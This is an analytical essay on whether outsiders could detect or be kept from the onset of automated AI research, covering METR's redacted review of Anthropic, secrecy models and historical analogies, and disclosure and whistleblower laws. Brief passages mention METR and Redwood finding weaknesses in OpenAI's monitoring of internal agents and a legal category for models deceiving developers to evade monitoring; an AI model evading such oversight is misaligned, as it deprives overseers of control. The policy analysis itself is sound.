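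METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key areas. An evaluator without its own tests would have had to either trust a weak survey or reject a conclusion that was probably right. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's other evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for acceleration, was not public.

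### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but they thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's own figures fit that last point. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research as late as February, about four months after the faster trend began. AI was therefore not yet leading the work in the early part of the trend, although it could have sped up the people who were.

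Growth in training compute is only part of what a company spends on chips, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. He uses a model that came from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

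Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour. With the same compute, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. AI alone would then account for 46 percent of the speed-up, and the extra chips for the rest. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below 50 percent.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly contributed to the whole speed-up. But the distinction between chips and ideas still matters to a regulator, who can limit chips more easily, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules on research compute. METR did not verify how Anthropic divided its compute, so readers cannot determine from the public report how much extra compute the researchers received.

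Cotra works backwards from METR's figure to what it implies about the people doing the research. Capabilities improve through better software and larger training runs. Suppose that out of every 100 units of progress, software used to provide 60 and larger runs 40. If total progress doubles to 200 while the runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to provide 160, so it has to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts this speedup at two to three times.

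Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on about ten times, with a wide margin. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about twelve times with the company's internal models.

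That agreement depends on how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grows, which Anthropic knows and outsiders don't. If compute grows in step with labour, as Tadepalli assumes, a 2.7-fold gain in software needs only 2.7 times as much of both, rather than seven times as much labour, and the staff's estimates would be much too high.

The published multiples are easy to confuse because they describe different things:

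| Multiple | What it describes | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15–1.2 | Overall AI progress, estimated from outside | *My picture of the present in AI* |
| 1.9 | Growth in index scores since October 2025, compared with before | METR |
| More than 2 | Researchers' output, inferred from code merged in the second quarter | Kwa |
| 4 | Researchers' output in March, by their own estimate | Anthropic |
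| About 10 | Speed of research labour needed to double overall progress | Cotra |
| More than 45 | Code per engineer in the third quarter, compared with 2024 | Anthropic's filing |

A journalist could cite the top row for a calm story or the bottom row for an alarming one. The second row comes closest to the definition of onset based on pace. None of the six rows measures whether one gain leads to a larger one.

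### A verdict without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. The table includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

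The redactions make some of METR's claims harder to assess than others. The index scores and METR's ranges remain, so an outsider can at least dispute the method behind the doubling. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI, which leaves outsiders little to dispute. The same applies to METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, because the discussion of individual bottlenecks is also missing.

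A verdict from METR is still evidence when its grounds are secret, but its strength depends on how likely METR would have been to reach it if it were false. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30 percent chance that the pace had doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80 percent of the time if it had happened and 20 percent of the time if it had not. After such a report, the reader should put the chance at 63 percent. If the evidence were public, rival experts could find mistakes in it, and a false report might stand in only 5 percent of the cases where the pace had not doubled. A report that stood would then raise the estimate to 87 percent. These figures are invented, but the difference fairly illustrates how much redaction weakens the verdict as evidence.

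METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, which should make the verdict more credible. It also does not seem to have stopped looking too soon because it found what it expected. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Other facts are reasons for caution about METR's review. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. None of this makes the main finding wrong, but a company that can cancel a check can do so because the check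 is going badly for it, and readers can't tell whether that was the reason.

Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR found it more informative, but warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. More informative evidence can make an estimate more precise without raising or lowering it. The fact that METR saw more therefore deserves some weight, but it doesn't justify guessing what METR saw.

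Anthropic's agreement with the verdict also lends it some support, though less than a second assessment would. The company supplied the data and has had reasons to stress both its progress, as it sells shares, and the danger, as its chief executive calls for a slowdown. A separate team given the same records could show whether most competent evaluators would read them as METR did, but would not protect against errors in the records.

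Most people received the finding in a much shorter form. Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) brought it to readers in Pennsylvania by the next day. Its opening sentence said Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. The longer delay came before the evaluator reported, because the faster trend began in October 2025 and the public heard of it from an outside evaluator about thirteen months later. Part of that time was needed for the trend to become clear.

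### What governments can see

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the leading public bodies for testing AI, but it has no power to compel companies to open their records and depends on agreements with developers. It can learn a great deal about the models that companies lend it. To detect the onset of automated AI research, it would also need company data on staff time, compute use and the scores of unreleased models. METR saw these kinds of data but could not fully publish them.

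On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

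A month after publication, a committee of elected legislators therefore had no more evidence than a reader of METR's website. White also expressed support for the company's work with AISI, but didn't offer a way for the institute to check the omitted evidence on the committee's behalf. Such a check would address Anthropic's stated worry, since officials could read the material without passing it to a rival company.

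The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would replace a request with a legal demand, and it would have to specify what Congress wanted. METR's table of redacted subjects would be a good place to start.

### The companies with less outside scrutiny

METR's assessment covers one company, which volunteered. The nearest equivalent for the others is an exercise METR carried out earlier in 2026. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

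However, METR was asking a different question, which was whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company and whether they had the means, motive and opportunity. Answering it requires some of the same access, because an evaluator has to know what agents are allowed to do. But a company can give its agents wide permissions without doing research any faster, and the four companies' cooperation did not produce a public estimate of how fast their research was moving. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI at work between February and April, which again relied on self-reports.

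OpenAI has let outsiders examine its oversight of internal agents more closely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitored those agents. The findings apply to the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the repairs. Monitoring matters for noticing the onset of automated research because it records what the agents do. If it misses some of their actions, the company's own count of automated work may be incomplete.

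*My picture of the present in AI* gives an informed guess that the models of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, are substantially worse than its rivals' at coding and machine-learning research, and that its speed-up from AI is much lower. But the essay also raises the possibility that most of DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models through a deal over compute. If so, an outsider could misjudge how much the company has automated by looking at the quality of its own models.

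Meta took part in METR's exercise on harmful agents, but has had no assessment like Anthropic's. The exercise's four participants did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese company. What Chinese developers disclose mostly concerns their finished models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it put the model three to six months behind the leading ones. Anyone can study a model whose weights are public, and it is useful to know the lag, but neither shows how many people the company needed to build the model or whether it would need fewer for the next one. If one of these companies automated its research first, METR would not have been invited to assess it and would have no record of how fast it worked before the change.

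## Whether an onset could be kept secret

An onset at a company METR has never visited could go unrecorded even if nobody there hid it. Whether a company could hide one on purpose is a separate question. The word "secrecy" can refer to either, since it covers active concealment, ordinary commercial confidentiality and simply not releasing something.

Active concealment means trying to make others believe something false. A company might invent a technical reason for delaying a model, or make the model do badly on tests. Commercial confidentiality means keeping methods and figures private, as drug and car makers do. Anthropic cited commercial confidentiality for its redactions to METR's report. Non-release means only that a company has not put a model on sale, perhaps because the model is unfinished, too expensive to run or dangerous.

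A company can announce a model without releasing it to the general public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic first gave more than 40 organisations access to the model, which was very good at finding security holes, so that they could prepare their defences. Anyone who followed the news knew that the model existed, but few could test it.

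Deliberate concealment requires the cooperation of everyone who knows the truth, and one person with good evidence can end it. But confidentiality and non-release don't require a conspiracy, and together they could hide an onset for months without anyone lying.

### The delay that already exists

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They found few public examples of how long internal deployment lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and presented it publicly in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

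Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guesses in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. Most of the examples fit this range, as does Anthropic's internal model of August 2026, which the public heard about roughly four months later.

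A delay of this length hides more progress as research speeds up, even if companies become no more secretive. If a company announces its results six months late and works at the old pace, outsiders are missing six months of progress. At twice the old pace, they are missing what used to take a year, and at ten times the old pace, what used to take five years.

The delay would also make progress look more sudden to the public. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an anonymous essay posted on an online forum, predicts that AI will become more useful fairly smoothly inside the companies but in jumps outside them. If companies keep releasing models at the same intervals while their research accelerates, each release will be a bigger step than the last. The public would see the acceleration, but only after each jump had happened.

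### Why a company might want to hide it

So far companies have mostly wanted to sell their best models soon after making them. Stix and colleagues expect that to change once AI can do the work of AI researchers, who are the scarcest and most expensive staff a company has. A company might then gain more from using a model itself than from selling access to it, which would also let rivals use it. In one set of interviews, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep advanced research systems internal.

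At least one company, Safe Superintelligence, has said since its founding in 2024 that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the company would very probably keep every earlier system to itself, including any that others would call human-level.

Besides these motives for non-release, Kokotajlo thinks leaders will have motives for concealment, because they will fear that the public will turn against them, that rivals will race harder to catch up, and that the government will shut them down or slow them. He expects them to tell the White House anyway, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who was already involved might see the whistleblower as a traitor. A handful of officials could therefore know about an onset while Congress, the public and most of the government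 did not.

The forum essay adds that a company might also hide its progress from the White House to avoid a government takeover, and that the host country's military might want secrecy for its own reasons. Companies' motives will differ, and several of these fears could equally lead a chief executive to publish, for instance to win public support for slowing everyone down. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, and the company publishes figures on its own automation.

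### Fewer people to keep quiet

The essay argues that automation weakens the usual objection to a large secret, that too many people would have to keep it, by removing many of those people. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot go home, meet a journalist or take a job with a rival. The company could record everything the AI workers write and erase their memories. The essay compares this with a secret weapons laboratory in a dictatorship, where guards, interrogations and constant surveillance are expensive and slow the work, whereas such measures would cost little when applied to software.

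A simple model shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has the same chance p of revealing it in a year, independently of the others:

chance that the secret holds = (1 − p)^(n × t)

Here n is the number of people who know and t is the time in years. With an invented p of 1 percent, the chances are:

| People who know | Secret holds for six months | Secret holds for a year |
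|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |
| 20 | 90% | 82% |

The formula depends only on the number of people who know multiplied by the time the work takes, so halving either one helps a company equally. Automated research could do both. But p would rise above 1 percent, because people are more likely to talk if they believe their employer is doing something dangerous or see colleagues losing their work to machines.

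The essay also suggests ways a company could lower p. It could use AI to watch employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing, keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects, and divide teams so that few people saw the whole project. It could also move junior researchers to other work instead of dismissing them, since a sudden wave of departures would attract attention. Stix and colleagues similarly describe how a company might open its best model to all staff, to selected teams or, at the extreme, to the chief executive alone.

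One reviewer of the essay doubted that companies would do this, because they respect their employees' wishes and are slow to reorganise. That describes most large firms fairly well. A company would also have to impose the controls before its staff had seen anything worth leaking. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's engineers had been watching AI take over their coding for well over a year, and the company's own publications had quoted some of them about it.

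### Why the secret might not hold

The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and gives several objections to the idea. One is that companies might need to learn from millions of customers to train their best models, and so would have to sell them. Kokotajlo agrees that such training would be hard to conceal, but he expects companies to manage without it.

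Raising the money secretly is a more immediate difficulty. The author's estimates of the cost of an intelligence explosion range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a central guess of $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, but they knew what they were buying. An AI company that raises money by showing off its products would have to persuade investors without showing them its best one. It could avoid this problem by selling weaker models, or by giving a few trading firms limited access to a strong one.

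Neither solution seems far-fetched, but the companies' behaviour in 2026 makes a long silence less likely. OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's mathematics, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders how much of its code Claude wrote. A commenter on the essay argues that abstract arguments about secrecy are inconclusive and that companies have so far seemed to prefer openness. The author answers that founders like publicity now because it brings in staff and capital. A company whose AI did the research would need fewer recruits, so recruitment would become a weaker reason for publicity at the onset.

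Large computing sites are the evidence that outsiders can check most easily, but they are weaker evidence of an onset than they seem, because companies would build most of the data centres beforehand and satellite photographs don't show what the chips are doing. One possible sign is a company running far more computing power than its customers could be using. Detecting this would require good estimates of both quantities, and the company could distort the estimate of customer use by selling a small, cheap model that seemed to need more chips than it did.

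Rivals are harder to deceive because competing researchers know which results are within reach, companies hire each other's staff, and governments spy. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American onset whether or not the American public does. He once thought that openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind partly because, if rivals will find out anyway, secrecy mainly hides the onset from the company's own society. In another reply under the essay, a commenter observes that a world with only one or two possible leaders would be easier to police, because everyone would know where to look.

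### The missing fission papers

Two twentieth-century secrets show how such arguments worked out in practice. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing on nuclear fission. The Americans who had been writing about it had stopped. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant secret work on a bomb.

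He was right. The physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues since 1939 not to publish fission research, and from 1940 an American committee asked journals to withhold papers. This censorship hid the details a bomb designer would want, but it also revealed that there was a bomb to design.

The silence was informative because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the first year after its discovery, so a reader knew how much to expect. Many physicists had left for war work such as radar, but their absence would have reduced the number of papers on many subjects, whereas here papers on the most exciting one had almost vanished. Noticing this also took a specialist, because few people would have known which papers were missing.

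The sign also came before the United States had chosen the sites for its large nuclear plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, when a spy plane would have found nothing to photograph. But the Soviet government had other evidence besides Flyorov's letter. Its spies had obtained a British report in the autumn of 1941 on the feasibility of a uranium bomb, and historians disagree about how much the letter contributed to the government's September 1942 decision to resume nuclear research.

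The bomb project later employed more than 100,000 people at once, most of whom did not know what they were making. As Kokotajlo points out, it stayed hidden from Congress, which its leaders feared would cut off the money, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and other physicists passed on details of the design, so Stalin knew more about the project than most American legislators did. Secrecy can keep a project from the people with a right to decide on it even when it fails to keep it from the rival it was meant to exclude.

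### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. Behind that front, tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons.

Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. A far better clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a leak within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can cause anthrax, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible throughout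 the 1980s.

The secret came out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The physical evidence had been there for years, but it took an insider like him to explain what the buildings were for and how the parts fitted together. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

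Biopreparat operated for sixteen years before its first senior defector, or 240,000 person-years if it averaged 15,000 workers. Under the formula for leaks, the secret would not have lasted a month if each worker had a 1 percent chance of leaking it each year. The real chance was far lower because most workers knew only their own task, the state punished disclosure severely and hardly anyone could leave the country. These limits on what workers knew and could do mattered far more than the number of workers.

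### What AI research shares with these secrets

| Feature | American bomb project | Biopreparat | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | None in early 1942; enormous plants later | Plants that could pass for vaccine factories | Visible data centres whose use is hard to tell |
| Workforce | Over 100,000, few of whom knew the purpose | Tens of thousands, each knowing a part | Thousands, perhaps far fewer after automation |
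| Insiders who talked | Spies, within a few years | A senior defector, after about sixteen years | Staff who can resign and join a rival |
| Silence | Conspicuous | Not conspicuous | Hard to read, as companies already publish little |

AI research has a physical signature similar to that of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program. An accident might reveal the work, as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk nearly revealed Soviet bioweapons work, but a company could describe a misbehaving research agent as an ordinary software fault.

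The AI research workforce is much closer to the opposite extreme. Engineers in San Francisco can change employers, and California law generally prevents a company from barring them from working for a competitor. They also live among people who would understand what they said, so it is hard to believe that one of today's large companies could conceal an onset for years. Concealing it for six months seems more plausible, particularly if most employees saw only their own part of the work and the few who saw all of it owned a lot of the company's shares.

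Flyorov's method has become harder to use because AI companies have been disclosing less for ordinary reasons. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then dropped to 40, according to an Axios report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that "the most capable models are now the least transparent". The transparency index had meanwhile added new questions and companies, so the drop partly reflects a different test. It also measures disclosure about models in general and was not designed to detect a hidden one. Even so, a reader looking for missing papers now has much less normal disclosure to compare the silence with.

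Requiring companies to publish their research pace could make silence stronger evidence of an onset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with no such duty stays quiet about its pace 90 percent of the time if it has reached the onset and 60 percent of the time if it has not. Its silence is then only 1.5 times as likely with an onset as without one. Now suppose that every company must publish the figure each quarter, and that a company hiding an onset misses the deadline 30 percent of the time, while other companies miss it 2 percent of the time. A missing report would then be 15 times as likely with an onset as without one, and would be worth investigating at once.

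### What California requires

No law in force in early December 2026 creates that duty. The law that comes closest is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

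The law treats the three forms of secrecy differently. It limits concealment by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It allows confidentiality by letting a company cut trade secrets from the documents it has to publish, provided that the company describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. Non-release postpones the most informative public document, the report on a model's risks, because a company doesn't have to publish it until it deploys the model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to somebody else.

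Stix and colleagues had looked for this gap in more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed or proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include a company's own use. SB 53 rules out that reading but covers internal use separately. A large developer has to publish a general account of how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

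The public cannot see these internal-use summaries. The law exempts them from California's public records act and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, without names, but the law requires no such report on the summaries. The law also lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries among the documents they may share.

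Officials might not learn of an onset from them either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escape control. Tripling the speed of research would not meet this definition by itself. A company would have to report the speedup only if its own risk assessment linked it to a catastrophic risk.

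The duty is narrower still because the summaries concern only "frontier models", those above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research institute LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information in January 2026.

Suppose a company does meet the definition. Its new internal model doubles the pace of its research in March, and it starts selling the model in September. If its risk assessors think the change could lead to a catastrophe, a few officials in California might receive a summary by June. The law doesn't entitle anyone else to a report until September, when the model may already have helped to build its successor.

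Developers must report safety incidents to the state faster, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Two of the four kinds require a death or an injury, a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 18 minutes in the spring of 2026, when its revenue was running at $30 billion a year.

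### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration site for developers on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports, too, are exempt from the state's public records law. None of the incidents it lists would cover a company whose research had merely sped up. The size thresholds match California's, but fines can reach $3 million for repeat offences, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

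A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concentrating on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let officials in different states compare reports, but it would not give the public any information.

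The European Union's rules come from its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. In early 2025, Stix and colleagues found that the third draft of the code named the automation of AI research as a capability that could create systemic risk. The European Commission published the final code that July, and its powers to enforce the underlying duties were due to start in August 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send detailed reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets summaries at most.

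Here too, the rules are weakest for models that nobody outside the company can buy. Under the code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, but the full report isn't due until around the time the model enters the European market. The preamble to the AI Act also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents qualify, though a regulator could reply that research on the next product is essential to providing it. Until a regulator or court settles the point, Europe's right to information about purely internal models is uncertain.

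| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | Safety frameworks; a report on each model at release; yearly incident totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registrations; incident reports | Safety frameworks; reports on models |
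| EU code of practice | Final and voluntary, backed by the AI Act | Reports on models and serious incidents | Summaries in some cases |

The clearest official warning so far is Anthropic's notice to investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That notice came from securities law, not from any of these rules. Securities law requires disclosure to everyone at once, though it was not written to detect an onset and a company can avoid the requirement by staying private.

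### Employees who want to speak

Inspections and satellites did little to expose Biopreparat, so much depends on whether an AI company's employees can safely reveal a secret onset, as Pasechnik revealed that program. SB 53 forbids companies to punish "covered employees" who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group.

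It is unclear how narrowly the law applies. LawAI thinks a court could interpret it to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Someone unsure whether the law covered them might well decide to keep quiet.

Other employees have a different route, because California already protects staff who report violations of the law to the government, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to extra precautions once research has doubled in speed. An engineer who trains models and sees the company pass that point without taking those precautions could report the violation. Without such a commitment in the framework,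 the engineer would probably have no protection for reporting the same evidence.

The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so an employee who tells a newspaper isn't protected. California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. An employee who sues has better prospects, because once retaliation looks likely, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Europe's whistleblower directive also protects relatives who might suffer for a report. LawAI points out that protecting relatives would help in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

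Somebody also has to believe the whistleblower. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical researcher who posts online that the intelligence explosion has begun, and predicts that most readers would dismiss the post as hype. One reply adds that a company could spread false leaks until nobody listened to a true one. Other replies suggest that people might be convinced by records of a model carrying out research on its own, internal papers describing the breakthrough, or a large body of correspondence about it. Pasechnik was convincing because he had run an institute and could answer detailed questions. An engineer who had seen only one part of a divided project would have less to offer, and might have to break the law or a contract to take documents that would make up for it.

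### Making secrecy harder

Kokotajlo proposes measures that would depend less on individual courage. Companies would commit to publishing their best internal scores once their models pass agreed levels, and governments would then make this compulsory. Companies would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models they use internally, and let employees criticise the company's safety case in public without asking permission. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn certain things sooner as a result. Stix and colleagues prefer to limit sensitive information to selected staff and government agencies, and suggest that companies might provide it in exchange for energy supplies and help with security. Less information would leak to rivals under their proposal, but the public would still depend on officials to raise the alarm.

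American policy has begun to address the gap. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to meet. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's advisers recommended on 18 November mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training and development, transparency into automated AI research, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

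The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that a Californian bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two thirds of the legislature vote to treat it as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028. Before then, a company in California that reached the onset with an unreleased model could keep this from the public until the model went on sale, without breaking the law or lying.

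## How analysts misread evidence they already have

In most of the surprises that historians have studied, the victims had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Heuer's chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* concludes that major intelligence failures usually come from bad analysis, not from a lack of information. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) describes the paradox that significant failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

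Hindsight makes this finding look somewhat stronger than it is. After an attack, investigators know which reports to look for, and few people search the files for equally alarming reports that weren't followed by an attack. Even so, the two most closely studied cases show that an organisation can hold the decisive reports and miss their meaning.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The analyst Roberta Wohlstetter published the classic study of Pearl Harbor in 1962. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* quotes her verdict: "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher since 1940. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. On 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning".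 In the first days of December, Japanese warships changed their radio call signs for the second time in a month, American naval intelligence lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, and Tokyo ordered embassies to destroy their codes.

Wohlstetter used "signals" for the evidence that pointed to the attack on Pearl Harbor and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence. Telling them apart is so hard that people in national security named the difficulty after her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Tokyo was also asking its consulates about ships in other ports, so its interest in Honolulu looked less unusual at the time than it does now. Radio traffic from Japan's carriers had disappeared before, when they were in home waters. Japan's destruction of its codes meant war, but not necessarily in Hawaii.

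US officials expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia, and Japan did strike there within hours of attacking Pearl Harbor. Most of the signals fit the attack they expected, which made the other one harder to notice. Observers of AI could make a similar mistake. Companies are buying more chips, which explains much of the faster progress, so observers may not look for another cause, such as automated research.

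About an hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, a destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. The fleet's commander waited for confirmation because he had received so many false submarine reports. Radar operators then saw a large group of aircraft approaching, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from California. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article that the CIA later declassified, Northridge also examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affected intelligence officers' views.

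### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely because of a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". According to the official inquiry by the Agranat Commission (1974), the theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. An analyst who believed that Egypt lacked the aircraft could therefore rule out war on both fronts, regardless of tank movements.

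The theory was a sensible inference at first. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and a well-placed source had supplied evidence that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range bombers and missiles before he would fight. But in late 1972, Sadat decided on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stop within the protection of its own anti-aircraft missiles, so he no longer needed to bomb Israeli airfields.

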